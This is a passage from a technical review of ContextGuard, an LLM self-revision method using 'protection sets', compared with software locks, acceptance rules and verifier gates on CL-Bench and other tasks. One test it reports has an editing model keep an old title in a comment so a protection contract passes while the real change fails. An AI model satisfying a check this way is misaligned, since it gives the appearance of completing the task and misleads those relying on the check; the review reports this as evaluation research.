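The further check depends on which of CL-Bench's four categories the task belongs to. For tasks that apply specialist knowledge, a separate prompt covers format, including headings, ordering, length and forbidden content. For procedures, another prompt covers the order of steps, hand-offs between agents and safety conditions. For rulebooks and data analysis, Jin and colleagues add the extra questions to the audit itself. All of these checks are prompts, so a language model has to judge even whether a response meets a word limit.

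The label "confirmed" therefore overstates how well the entries in lists A and B have been checked. It means only that the model that wrote the draft reviewed the entry and still judged it correct. The audit prompt calls for specific, concrete entries but not for a verdict on every requirement, so some requirements may appear in neither set.

### What the model receives when it revises

The revision prompt contains the task, the draft and both sets. Each entry has a tag that shows where it came from, such as "missed", "wrong" or "confirmed-data". The prompt introduces the protected entries as confirmed correct or already satisfied, and adds: "Do not modify, delete, contradict, or weaken them." Six rules follow:

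- Fix only the issues in the fix set.
- Preserve everything in the protection set.
- Don't rewrite unrelated parts.
- Don't introduce facts or rules that the task doesn't support.
- Keep the required format and structure.
- Return only the revised answer.

The third rule partly protects requirements that the audit left off both lists. But the prompt treats the two sets unevenly. It describes entries in the fix set as things that "may be" faults, yet it includes an instruction to fix them and none to check first whether they are real. Jin and colleagues write that the model corrects only "verified problematic regions", but no step in the method verifies them.

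### The revision guard

After the revision, the guard looks for signs of damage. It doesn't grade the answer again. It rejects the revision if any of three conditions holds:

- The revision's length has fallen below a set fraction of the draft's.
- The revision appears to remove or contradict something in the protection set.
- The draft had a clear structure, such as a list, table or set of sections, and the revision has collapsed or substantially altered it without a reason in the fix set.

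Jin and colleagues don't state the fraction. None of the eight prompts they print is for the guard, so it's also unclear whether a program or a model determines that protected content is missing.

The length condition checks only for shortening, so it would not have caught the library's rewrite, which was longer than its draft. The second condition might have caught it, but only if the audit had put the word limit in the protection set. The guard also accepts or rejects each revision as a whole. If a revision repairs three faults and deletes one protected fact, rejecting it brings back all three faults.

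### Instructions and locks

The model receives the protection set as a list of statements in its prompt. It still rewrites the whole answer, and nothing stops it from leaving out a protected sentence or changing a protected number. The guard can't make the model comply, but it may discard the result afterwards.

*RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) protects text with software instead. The software edits documents written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Each edit has a contract that specifies which files the model may change, the maximum number of changed lines, and exact strings that must remain. The software does not save an edit that breaks its contract. In one example, the model has to change a paper's title, and the contract allows two changed lines in one file and protects the author's name and two section labels.

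Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* makes the same distinction for Claude Code, its coding agent. Developers can write standing instructions in a project file, but these only inform the model's choices, and nothing enforces them. A developer who wants certain actions stopped every time needs a piece of software called a hook.

### Wording, facts and properties of the whole answer

A lock of this kind is good at protecting wording, but much of what people want to keep isn't a particular string of words.

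| What to protect | Example in the library notice | What a revision may still change | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The date appears as "9 March" | Everything around it | Search for the string |
| A fact | The Hill Road branch stays open | The sentence that says so | Read the sentence |
| A property of the whole answer | At most 100 words, friendly tone | Any sentence, if the property survives | Count the words, or judge the tone |

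The friendly tone depends on the whole text, so one stiff new sentence could spoil it even if every old sentence survived. Software that locks strings can preserve the old sentences but can't guarantee the tone. A written instruction can at least mention the tone, which is the main appeal of a protection set for requirements that no program can check.

ContextGuard mixes all of these in one list. Its tags record which check produced each entry, but not how strictly to read it. In one published case, a recipe assistant for a food company must avoid peanuts and dairy and include at least one of the company's products. A user whose coconut pie has failed asks for a no-bake peanut butter pie that takes less than five minutes to prepare. The draft offers a sunflower seed pie made with the company's Raw Honey, which takes five minutes to prepare and an hour to chill. It fails two of the 15 requirements,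 the limit on preparation time and a ban on baking or chilling.

The protection set for this draft had an entry saying that it included the Raw Honey. The revision replaced the honey with the company's strawberry jam, and the guard allowed the change. This violated the entry if it protected the honey itself, but not if it protected the requirement to include a company product, since the jam is also one. The revised answer met all 15 requirements, so a strict lock on the honey would have served no purpose. The recipe is still doubtful, because the filling for six people is only two tablespoons of jam, a quarter of a cup each of powdered sugar and almond milk, and some vanilla and salt.

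### The game-night case

Jin and colleagues use another case to show why the protection set matters. The model plays a shy newcomer at a Dungeons & Dragons evening, who controls the group's healer and badly wants the others to like them. One player demands healing at once. Another, whose character is close to death, is holding back two monsters with a spell. The healer has one suitable spell left, and the model must choose an action and declare it in tentative, approval-seeking language. The answer has 13 requirements in all, and the four versions differed on two of them:

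| Version | Requirements met | Tentative language | Shows that healing spells are limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, without the reminder | 12 of 13 | Yes | No |
| Draft, with the reminder | 13 of 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Revision without the protection set | 12 of 13 | No | Yes |
| Revision with the full method | 13 of 13 | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows support the method, since the revision kept the tentative tone only when it used the protection set.

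But the draft already met all 13 requirements before the revision, so returning it unchanged would have scored just as well. The discussion of the case credits the full method with adding the missing awareness that spells are limited, although the scores show that the reminder had already added it.

The audit nevertheless listed 12 possible faults and 19 entries to protect. Its suggestions included having the newcomer thank people more excessively, take more blame and show more anxiety about mistakes. Some of these have a basis in the character's instructions, but none was needed to meet the 13 requirements, so the protection set was preventing harm from a revision that the audit should not have started.

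Another criticism in the audit was that the spoken declaration could have been more tentative. The revision without the protection set seems to have worked from the same criticisms, since it added lines about self-blame and about who seemed happy or frustrated. It lost the tentative tone even though it had apparently been told to strengthen it. The protection set may have helped by listing things the draft had done well, such as apologising and asking "I hope that's okay?" Or the two revisions may have differed for some other reason. Jin and colleagues print only the opening of each answer, which doesn't include the declaration, so readers can't compare the tone.

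The full method's answer also has a new flaw. A line about the newcomer's anxiety level appears once in the draft but three times, in identical words, in the answer. It includes the worry "what if my choice causes us to fail?", which comes almost word for word from an entry in the fix set. The answer still scored 13 out of 13 because no requirement forbade repetition, and the guard didn't reject it. A protection set can list only what the audit identifies, and few audits would record that a draft doesn't repeat itself.

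### If the audit is wrong

The method works only if the audit correctly identifies what the draft already gets right, the protected entries are compatible with the repairs, and the model follows both lists. The game-night audit reported faults in a draft that met every requirement. The protection set can limit the damage from such false alarms if it includes the requirements they concern.

The opposite mistake puts a real fault in the protection set, and the model then has an instruction to preserve it. Suppose a draft meets 80 of 100 requirements, and the audit confirms 72 of those 80 but also confirms eight of the 20 that the draft fails. One protected entry in ten is now wrong. A model that obeys the list perfectly can repair at most 12 of the 20 faults, so its correction rate can't exceed 60%. More generally, if the audit wrongly confirms a share a of the unmet requirements, then for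 a perfectly obedient model

c ≤ 1 − a

An ordinary revision sometimes repairs a fault that nobody noticed. Protecting the fault removes even that chance.

One of the published cases seems to include such a mistake. A user asked for two lists in plain text, and the judge failed the first answer for not using it. The audit still confirmed that the draft gave "plain text with bold headers". The mistake is partly understandable, because the assistant's standing instructions called for bold headers in plain explanations. The final answer moved further from plain text by keeping the bold headers and adding notes in italics. The judge passed it as plain text anyway, so the score counts the change as a repair.

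The same answer shows how uncertainty in an audit can carry over into the text. The audit left open whether the direction of movement was an independent variable. The final answer still lists it as one, with a new note underneath that it may not be.

A requirement can also end up in both the fix set F and the protection set P. In the pie case, the confirmed facts listed the request for less than five minutes' preparation as met, while the fix set included the objection that five minutes is not less than five. The definitions of F and P allow this overlap, and ContextGuard has no step that removes it. The model correctly followed the fix set and cut the time to three minutes.

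Park's work suggests two ways to make an audit more reliable. Language models are poor at counting long stretches of text, so Park used a program to count characters and asked the model only whether the total fell within the required range. The model also judged each type of constraint in a separate prompt. When one prompt covered all of them, the share of evaluations that produced a usable score fell from 97.3% to 52.7%. ContextGuard's main audit covers everything in one prompt, which may be hard for a small model.

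### If a protected entry blocks the repair

A correct audit can still produce two sets that no revision can satisfy together. Listing requirements in the protection set, rather than the exact words that meet them, leaves the model more room to revise. In the 99-word version of the library's draft, the model has to cut two words to make room for the date. It can easily do so if the protection set lists the word limit, the open branches and the friendly tone, but not if the set lists every sentence as written.

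A software lock can conflict with the requested change. In one test by Chen and colleagues, the task was to replace a placeholder title, but the contract, written by a language model, protected a longer string containing the old title. One editing model refused to make the change. Another kept the old title in a comment, which satisfied the lock but failed a check on the finished document. RevGuard has a step for removing conflicting protections, but it didn't recognise the longer string.

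ContextGuard has no such step, and its prompt doesn't specify which set takes priority. The model has to choose, and its output may not show that it did. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily when two rules in a project file contradict each other.

A repair can also make a protected fact false. Suppose an invoice has the wrong quantity on one line, and the audit confirms the total because it matches the lines. Once the model corrects the quantity, the total has to change too, but the protection set forbids it. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026), a study of how one change to a document requires others, warns that a single missed change or unneeded edit in an invoice can cause significant errors. It suggests showing the user all proposed changes and applying only those they approve. A simpler precaution for a protection set would be to protect the relationship (the total equals the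 sum of the lines) instead of the number.

### If the model doesn't follow the list

Even with a correct audit and compatible sets, the method works only if the model follows the prompt. Results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that small models may not. Qwen3 4B, an older model of the same size as the one in ContextGuard's main tests, finished only 7.1% of the exact-length tasks, 29.8% of the lexical ones and 60.4% of the compositional ones. Size alone didn't solve the problem, since Qwen3 32B could still cut too much when told to shorten a text and add too little when told to lengthen one. The best models in the study finished nearly every task, so they are much more likely to follow the prompt.

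Long lists may be harder to follow than short ones. The game-night prompt had 31 entries across its two sets, on top of the task's own instructions. When Vasileva gave models several constraints at once, GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, met all of them less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half with three or fewer constraints. The models were writing from scratch, and protected entries should be easier to meet because copying the draft satisfies most of them. Still, Anthropic advises developers to keep each project file under 200 lines because models follow longer ones less reliably.

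*Grounded Optimization* (2026) also provides some evidence that written protections can work. Indukuri and Agrawal had models rewrite 25 invented CVs to suit job advertisements. Without safeguards, GPT-4.1-nano introduced 62 detected errors, mostly cloud-computing products that the original job entries hadn't mentioned. When the prompt told it to preserve details such as employers, qualifications and the number of bullet points, the detectors found no errors. The test is only weak evidence about preventing lost content, however, because the model never dropped more than one bullet point from any job even without the instructions. Indukuri and Agrawal also conclude that weaker models need software checks, but they didn't test the written instructions alone on any other model.

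When a model ignores a protected entry, the guard may reject the revision, and the answer keeps its original faults. If the guard misses the change, the result depends on what the entry was protecting. Losing the honey did no harm because the jam met the same requirement, but a deleted safety warning may have no substitute. A model can also be too cautious and leave real faults uncorrected because they are close to protected text. That would lower the correction rate along with the corruption rate, so a test of a protection set has to measure both.

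## What the tests of the protection set show

Jin and colleagues compared ContextGuard with plain self-refinement on CL-Bench. They also ran ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. One ablation removed the confirmed constraints and facts (lists A and B) that make up most of the protection set. The full method solved 60 more tasks than this version but broke almost the same share of individual requirements.

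### The benchmark

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn something new from a text and then use it. Experts wrote 500 texts and 1,899 tasks based on them, spending about 20 hours on each text and its tasks. Some texts describe invented things, such as the legal system of a fictional country, while others alter real material or cover niche subjects. The tasks involve specialist knowledge, rule systems, procedures, or drawing conclusions from data. Without the text, GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so a model can solve few of them using only what it already knows.

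Each task has a list of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average and as many as 114, and an answer must meet all of them to get any credit. In one task, a drone-delivery assistant has to refuse to skip safety checks and then write a safe alternative from the documentation. Gemini 3 Pro refused correctly, but its alternative left out the airspace clearance request and the delivery details. It got no credit because it met only two of the four requirements.

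In February 2026, the ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved an average of 17.2% of the CL-Bench tasks. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. LLM Stats' *CL-bench*, a page of benchmark scores, lists the newer MiniMax M3 at 20.5%. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable overall than any of these, and may score much higher on CL-Bench.

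### The judge

Dou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge all of an answer's requirements at once. Its verdicts agreed with those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max more than 90% of the time. Annotators who reviewed 100 answers also found the verdicts more than 90% accurate, although they could see GPT-5.1's reasons, which may have swayed them.

Jin and colleagues used a smaller open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, as the judge. It judged each requirement separately three times, and they took the majority verdict. They report over 90% agreement with the GPT-5.1 judge on a sample of tasks, but don't give the sample size. Because the judges differ, these scores aren't directly comparable with the ones above.

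Any two of the judge's three votes agreed on 88.3% of requirements and, for whether the whole task was solved, on 93.5% of tasks. The judge therefore split two to one on about 17.6% of requirements and 9.8% of tasks. Jin and colleagues also report that about 92% of the requirement verdicts and 97% of the task verdicts stayed the same when they scored the same answers again. Agreement is higher for tasks partly because most answers fail. Two judges that each passed 12% of answers at random, about the share that passed here, would agree 79% of the time.

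### ContextGuard against plain self-refinement

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 9.64% (183 tasks) | 10.43% (198 tasks) |
| Plain self-refinement | 10.48% (199 tasks) | Not tested |
| ContextGuard | 13.85% (263 tasks) | 15.80% (300 tasks) |

ContextGuard improved both models in all four categories. On the 4B model, it also reduced failures for all five types of requirement that Jin and colleagues tracked. Failures fell from 20.4% to 17.6% on conditional rules, from 24.8% to 21.8% on style and persona, and from 26.0% to 23.6% on format, but only from 24.7% to 24.4% on procedures. The 9B results are evidence that the whole method helps a second model, but the gains can't be credited to the protection set because Jin and colleagues didn't run an ablation on that model.

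To check whether ContextGuard beat self-refinement by breaking fewer finished answers, we need to know how many self-refinement broke. Jin and colleagues don't give that number, but it follows from their other figures. The first draft solved 183 tasks. Self-refinement ended with 199 solved tasks, of which 74 were new, so it kept 125 of the original 183 and broke 58. The table also includes the version of ContextGuard without lists A and B.

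| Qwen3.5-4B | Solved | Newly solved | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-refinement | 199 | 74 | 58 | +16 |
| ContextGuard without lists A and B | 203 | 108 | 88 | +20 |
| ContextGuard | 263 | 140 | 60 | +80 |

ContextGuard broke 60 tasks that the drafts had solved, two more than self-refinement did, so its whole advantage came from repairing failed drafts. The advantage was modest for drafts that missed one requirement, where ContextGuard solved 68 and self-refinement solved 52. It was larger for drafts that missed two or three, where ContextGuard solved 59 and self-refinement solved 20. Self-refinement also made some weak answers worse. The number of tasks with four or more unmet requirements rose from 906 to 931 after self-refinement and fell to 847 after ContextGuard.

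Jin and colleagues write that self-refinement used the same initial responses as ContextGuard. They don't specify whether these were the first drafts or the ones written with the reminder, so it's unclear whether the reminder gave ContextGuard better drafts to start from. ContextGuard revises the draft written with the reminder, but the table counts its losses relative to the first draft. Some of the 60 broken tasks may therefore have failed before the revision began.

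The published cases show that this can happen to single requirements. In one, the model coordinates a city's response to a flood and must order changes to pumps and gates where conditions call for them. The first draft met this requirement, the draft with the reminder failed it, and the final answer met it again. But across the three cases where Jin and colleagues scored the draft with the reminder separately, the reminder cut the number of unmet requirements from 17 to five before any revision. These are selected examples, though. Across the benchmark, ContextGuard without the reminder solved 12.22% of tasks, or 232. That is 31 fewer than with the reminder but 33 more than self-refinement, so the reminder can explain at most part of ContextGuard's advantage.

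### Removing the protection set

The evidence for the protection set comes from the ablation. Without lists A and B, ContextGuard broke 88 of the 183 solved tasks, compared with 60 for the full method, and solved 108 new tasks instead of 140. Protection can also increase the number of newly solved tasks, because a repair solves a task only if nothing else breaks.

Another ablation removed the whole audit, including the lists of possible faults, and the model solved 200 tasks (10.53%). Restoring the fault lists without lists A and B raised this only to 203. The fault lists apparently helped very little unless the prompt also listed what was right.

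These numbers are slightly inconsistent. The 203 solved tasks are 10.7% of 1,899, but the main ablation table gives 11.06%, or 210 tasks, for what seems to be the same version. Jin and colleagues don't explain the difference. If 210 is right, the full method leads by 53 tasks instead of 60, which doesn't change much.

They also mention that 39 answers were missing or failed in the run without lists A and B, and that they counted these as unsolved. This probably doesn't skew the comparison with the full run, because the same 39 tasks seem to be missing from every run. The detailed results for specialist knowledge cover 624 of the category's 663 tasks, exactly 39 fewer, and the solved tasks among those 624 add up to the category's full totals for both the first draft and ContextGuard. Even if the full run had all its answers, a method that solves about 14% of tasks would solve only five or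 six of those 39.

### Sixty more tasks, but hardly fewer broken requirements

The results for individual requirements are far less impressive:

| | Without lists A and B | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate c | 34.0% | 34.3% |
| Corruption rate γ | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| Net gain in requirements met | 1.65 points | 1.86 points |
| Tasks solved | 203 | 263 |

The difference in net gain is about 66 requirements out of 31,607, which seems small for a difference of 60 tasks. Jin and colleagues point to the all-or-nothing scoring, under which a few extra losses can stop a repaired answer from counting. That makes the result possible, since one requirement can decide a task, but a ratio of about one requirement per task would be remarkable. From the first draft to the final answer, the full method gained about 588 requirements and 80 tasks, or about seven requirements per task.

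The formula for the survival of a solved task, (1 − γ)^m, also predicts a much smaller effect than the one observed. For a task with 17 requirements, lowering γ from 9.5% to 9.3% should raise the chance of survival by about 4% in relative terms, but the number of solved tasks that survived rose by 29%, from 95 to 123.

So a slightly lower corruption rate can't be the main explanation. How the losses are distributed across answers could matter more, because more answers stay intact when the losses are concentrated in a few.

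The ablation's results are consistent with each other only if the protection set helped mainly with answers that were complete or nearly complete, and did little for the others or even harmed them. This is plausible, because most of what the audit confirms in a nearly correct draft will be correct, whereas a draft with many faults gives the audit more chances to confirm one by mistake. The protection set then discourages the model from repairing that fault. But this is a guess. It could be checked by counting how many answers ended up one, two or three requirements short, but Jin and colleagues publish those counts only for the first draft, self-refinement and the full method, not for the version without lists A and B.

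### How much could be noise

Jin and colleagues report no significance tests and no repeated model runs. Rough calculations show which of their results are likely to hold up.

The difference between corruption rates of 9.5% and 9.3% is too small to be meaningful. Each version broke around 2,200 requirements, and the gap of about 50 between them could easily be due to chance.

The repair and regression rates are probably also too high. If 8% of verdicts change when the judge grades the same text again, about 2,500 of the 31,607 requirements would change status without any revision. The full method's answers differed in status from the first drafts on about 5,000 requirements, so perhaps half of the apparent repairs and regressions come from inconsistent grading.

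The lead of 60 tasks is much harder to attribute to errors by the judge. With 97% agreement, about 57 task verdicts would change on a second scoring, but some would go up and others down. Because these changes mostly cancel, they would typically shift the difference between two versions by only about eight tasks.

A model's answers also vary by chance. If the tasks were independent, chance would typically change the difference by about 20 tasks, so a lead of 60 would be unlikely to be luck. But the 1,899 tasks share 500 texts, and a model that misreads a text may fail several tasks at once, so the estimate of 20 is probably too low.

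Repeated runs by other researchers show that scores on CL-Bench vary more for some models than for others. Dou and colleagues ran each of their ten models three times and found standard deviations between 0.1 and 1.4 points. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports three runs per model. The standard deviation was 0.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.6 for GPT-5.1, but 2.7 for Qwen3.5-27B, a larger relative of the models that ContextGuard used.

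The standard deviation of 2.7 points across the Qwen runs equals 51 tasks. If ContextGuard's results varied that much, a lead of 60 tasks could easily be due to chance. But if the tasks were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points, so something else probably differed between the Qwen runs.

Jin and colleagues had the model always choose its most likely next token, so rerunning the same prompts might produce nearly the same answers and reveal little. Rewording the prompts slightly would better test whether the lead persists.

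### What the ablation leaves open

Both versions of ContextGuard in the ablation use the reminder, so the reminder can't explain the lead of 60 tasks. But Jin and colleagues don't report how many tasks the draft with the reminder solved before revision, so we can't tell how much the protected revision improved on that draft. This matters because returning the draft unrevised would take less computation, and because the game-night draft already met every requirement before it was criticised in the audit.

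Removing lists A and B may also have weakened the revision guard, which then had fewer protected entries to check for. The full version broke 28 fewer tasks than the ablated version, but some of that difference may have come from the guard returning the earlier draft rather than from the model following the list. Jin and colleagues don't report how often the guard did this.

On the other hand, the ablation may understate the value of protection. It removed the requirements that the general audit had confirmed, but apparently kept list O, the requirements that had passed the separate format and procedure checks. Prompts for tasks with those checks may therefore still have included a partial protection set.

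ContextGuard didn't help with every kind of task. CL-Bench divides its four categories into 18 subcategories. Compared with the first draft, ContextGuard raised the score in 15 of these and left two unchanged, but its score on instructional procedures fell from 14.0% to 5.3%, or from eight solved tasks to three out of 57.

One of those three is the pie recipe, which the first draft had failed, so at most two of the original eight survived and ContextGuard broke at least six. At its overall break rate of 33%, it would break six or more of eight about 2% of the time. With 18 subcategories, one result this bad could still be luck, but anyone who wants to use the method for recipes or manuals should test it first. Jin and colleagues present the pie recipe as a success and don't discuss the fall.

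They also make too much of another small group. They write that self-refinement "collapses" on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens, but the number of solved tasks fell from seven to four, out of 133. ContextGuard solved 11. These numbers are too small to show that protection matters more in long texts.

All the tests used a single round of revision, and the ablation covered one small model. A stronger model might benefit more from protection because it follows the list more faithfully, or benefit less because it leaves correct content alone without being reminded.

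### Later work on CL-Bench

The results of Zhong and colleagues suggest that self-revision can make even a stronger model lose requirements it had already met. GPT-5.1's direct answers solved 22.6% of the tasks and met 76.0% of the requirements. With a self-reflection procedure, it met only 71.2% of the requirements, and again the task score didn't reflect the loss, rising slightly to 23.0%. If self-reflection started from answers as good as the direct ones, it broke at least 6% of the requirements those answers had met.

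Zhong and colleagues' own method has the model list the task's requirements before drafting an answer, then check the draft against the list and repair it. This solved 28.1% of tasks and met 81.1% of requirements, compared with 23.7% and 70.7% when the model made the list only after drafting. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a finished draft already has a structure that is hard to change. ContextGuard's audit also comes after the draft, so ContextGuard might do better if the model listed the requirements first.

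The checking step in this method also lists parts of the answer to preserve and passes that list to the repair step. The list is a protection set, though Zhong and colleagues don't call it one. They ran 17 ablations, but none removed only that list, so its contribution is unknown. Unlike Jin and colleagues, they had people check their gains. Three annotators compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced which. In 92 cases, a majority confirmed that the new method had solved a task that the direct answer had failed.

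The system in *Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead turns the text's rules into a checklist and small checking programs, and requests minimal edits when the programs find at least two violations. It raised Kimi K2.5's score from 15.4% to 21.4%, but Qwen3-Next-80B's only from 11.9% to 12.4%. Neither team compared its method with ContextGuard, and nobody else appears to have repeated the ablation of lists A and B.

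## Testing the result, limiting the edit and rejecting bad revisions

A protection set lists what a draft gets right and relies on the model to keep it. The rival view is that the model may change any of the text, as long as the new version still does everything the old one did. This suits programs well, because users care about what a program does rather than its exact code, and software can test that behavior after every revision.

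### Protecting outcomes and leaving the text free

In *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write and revise solvers, which are programs for problems such as planning delivery routes. A solution is feasible if it obeys the problem's rules, for example by visiting every customer exactly once. After each revision, software ran the solver on a few sample inputs, usually five, and counted the feasible solutions.

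Under two earlier methods, HeuriGym and RefineEvo, some solvers went from succeeding on all five inputs to failing on all five in a single revision. Cao and colleagues measured the size of a revision by splitting both programs into overlapping sequences of five tokens:

distance = 1 − (sequences in both programs) / (sequences in either program)

The distance runs from 0 for an unchanged program to 1 for a completely new one. The two plotted collapses followed revisions with distances of 0.56 and 0.83.

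Their own method, DiSH, narrows the permitted changes as the solver succeeds on more inputs:

| Inputs solved | Mode | What the model may change |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | Broad | Anything, including the whole algorithm |
| 40% to under 80% | Moderate | Preferably the logic of individual steps; the algorithm only if it seems unsuited to the problem |
| 80% to under 100% | Conservative | Numerical settings, and logic that bears directly on the failures |
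| 100% | Protected | Normally nothing; a numerical setting if the change is clearly useful and safe |

In every mode, the model may correct an outright mistake, such as a wrong loop limit, even in code that the successful inputs also use. The Moderate prompt tells the model to protect those inputs by checking that they still succeed, "not by treating any particular block of existing code as off-limits". The prompt also shows which inputs already succeed, so DiSH has its own protection list, made up of test results instead of passages.

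Cao and colleagues scored the finished solvers on new inputs, using an index out of 100 that combines the share of feasible solutions with their quality. Across nine problems and four models, the three versions of DiSH averaged between 78.2 and 80.3. HeuriGym scored 67.4, EoH scored 67.3, and the other four methods scored between 54.3 and 58.0.

Most of the gain came from limiting the changes. Adding only the limits to HeuriGym raised its score to 76.4, while adding only DiSH's better-organised feedback raised it to 69.0. Among runs that solved every sample input at some point, the limits also raised the share that continued to do so from 40.0% to 92.3%. This increase is less impressive than it looks, because a model in Protected mode normally returns the program unchanged, and simply stopping would have preserved every success.

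The more informative test compared DiSH's changing limits, which scored 72.8, with fixed ones. Permanent Broad mode scored 69.1 and permanent Conservative mode 65.4. Small edits are a poor choice when a program fails on most inputs. In one run, the solver succeeded on one of five inputs, and after the model replaced the solver's whole algorithm, it succeeded on all five. A protection set that locked the old algorithm would have prevented that improvement.

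DiSH doesn't reject anything during the loop. If a revision does damage, the model starts its next revision from the damaged version.

### Two rules for accepting a revision

An acceptance rule compares each revision with the current version and discards it if it fails the comparison. ContextGuard's revision guard is a loose example, since it looks for signs of damage. A system that can check every constraint on both versions has two simple options:

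- The strict rule accepts a revision only if it repairs something and every constraint met before is still met.
- The total rule accepts a revision only if the number of met constraints rises.

The strict rule allows no regressions, while the total rule allows them if repairs outnumber them. *AbstRAG* (2026) describes a method for improving document search that applies a strict test, adopting a change only if a replay of already solved cases shows no regression.

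The strict rule can get stuck. Suppose the library's notice has to list three open branches, but the draft opens with "Two branches stay open" and leaves out Mill Lane. The possible edits affect four requirements as follows:

| Version | Lists all three branches | Gives Mill Lane's hours | Stated number matches the list | At most 100 words | Total met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
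| Adds Mill Lane and its hours | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Changes "two" to "three" | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Makes both changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

Each change makes the stated number wrong if made alone, so the strict rule rejects it. The notice never gets worse, but it continues to meet just two requirements unless the model makes both changes in the same revision. The total rule accepts the addition of Mill Lane and then the corrected number.

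The total rule can get stuck too. If the library hadn't asked for Mill Lane's hours, adding the branch would repair one requirement and break another, leaving the total unchanged. Accepting ties would solve this, but the loop could then alternate between versions with the same total. More seriously, the total rule treats all requirements alike, so it would accept a revision that adds two missing headings but deletes a safety warning. Developers can avoid this by applying the strict rule to essential requirements and the total rule to the rest.

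A system that keeps the best version always lets the model continue from its latest version, even a bad one, and returns the best one at the end. In the library's case, the model could change the number first, drop to one requirement met, then add Mill Lane and reach four. Both acceptance rules would have blocked the first step. With this method, though, the model may spend its remaining rounds repairing damage. *Mi-Memory* (2026), a paper on a memory system for personal assistants, describes a compromise in which the system restores its best version if the current one falls too far below it.

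DiSH also returns its best version, so a late collapse wastes rounds but doesn't spoil the result.

### An acceptance rule in practice

*ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) combines the two rules in video streaming software. The system has five fixed methods for choosing picture quality, and a language model rewrites the short rules that select among them. When a new kind of network appears, the model proposes new rules and a simulator tests them on every kind of network seen so far. The system adopts them only if the average viewing score rises by at least 0.01 and no network's score falls more than 0.01 below its own best.

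Over three repetitions, the system accepted 12 of the model's 40 proposals. The average score across nine networks rose from 1.43 to 1.79, while the average for the five original networks barely changed, from 1.583 to 1.581. Only four of the rejected proposals had made an earlier network worse by more than the margin.

He and Liu also tried a small neural network in place of the written rules. The system rejected all 24 retrained versions because each did worse on at least one of the original five networks, even though it did better on the newest one, so the average stayed at 1.496. Without the acceptance rule, the average reached 1.518, but the average on the original networks fell from 1.548 to 1.436. Whether the gain justifies that loss depends on who still uses the original networks.

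The required gain can also block useful changes that are too small on their own. In one repetition, the system rejected four proposals that each improved a single network slightly. The language model later combined the same idea with two other changes, and the system accepted the combination.

A margin for small losses needs a fixed reference point. If the system compared each version only with the previous one, ten successive losses of 0.01 would add up to 0.1. He and Liu prevent this by comparing new scores with each network's best score. For the same reason, *EvalRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing and repairing AI models, keeps the original version available for every later comparison.

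The strict rule also needs a consistent check. Suppose a draft meets 17 requirements, a revision keeps them all, and the judge independently fails 11.5% of met requirements by mistake, the error rate of Canaverde and colleagues' judge. The judge would report at least one false regression about 84% of the time, and the strict rule would then reject the revision. He and Liu had a similar problem, because average scores varied by 0.026 between random simulations. They tested the old and new rules on identical simulations, so most of the random variation cancelled out.

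Rejected revisions can still be useful. *MOSCOPT* (2026) describes a system that includes in the next prompt summaries of rejected edits and their effects on the score, so that the model can avoid proposing them again.

### Verifiers as critics and as gates

In *Divide-Verify-Refine*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used external tools instead of the model to check constraints. They had found that small models were right only 53% to 57% of the time when judging whether an answer met a constraint, little better than guessing. The model only has to split the instruction into separate constraints and choose a tool for each, such as a sentence counter. The tool checks the answer and describes any fault, for example that it needs two more bullet points.

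The model repairs one constraint at a time, with examples of similar repairs in its prompt. On tasks with six constraints, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of fully correct answers from 25.3% to 49.6%. A method that relied on the model's own criticism reached only 25.7%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat constraints as independent. A repair counts as successful if it satisfies its target constraint, even if it breaks another that the model must then repair. The verifier only critiques the output, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues. Their lexical and compositional tasks each came with a human-written answer that met every constraint, so the problems on which models got stuck were solvable.

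A verifier becomes a gate when it can reject a revision. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* describes such a system for adjusting the difficulty of reading passages. A program calculates a passage's school grade level as the average of four readability formulas. If the result is outside the target range, the model replaces words, restructures sentences, or does both. The program accepts the edit only if it passes two tests:

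- The grade level is now within the range, or closer to its middle than before.
- The passage still has enough of the source's names, numbers and keywords.

The second test gives the passage a content score:

score = 0.45 × names kept + 0.35 × numbers kept + 0.20 × keywords kept

Each term is a fraction between 0 and 1. The score must be at least 0.72, or 0.85 for some edits. The model has up to five rounds.

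In 240 runs with three models, between 92.5% and 98.8% of passages reached the target range, in fewer than two rounds on average. When models wrote a passage from a single prompt, only 21.1% to 31.6% did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the loop started from an existing passage. The loop also edited each passage until it satisfied the formula used to score the results, so the results don't show that readers would find the passages easier or harder.

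The content test can pass edits that drop or reverse information. If a passage keeps all its names and keywords but loses four of its five numbers, it scores exactly 0.72, which is enough when the lower threshold applies. The paper gives another example, in which changing "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would pass because the number is still there. The program also checks the word count when the model first writes a passage, but the acceptance test for later edits doesn't include this check.

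### Limiting the edit to a patch

In the loop above, the model is asked to make small edits. A patch format, like the string replacements of Claude's text editor tool, enforces this because the software leaves everything outside the patch unchanged.

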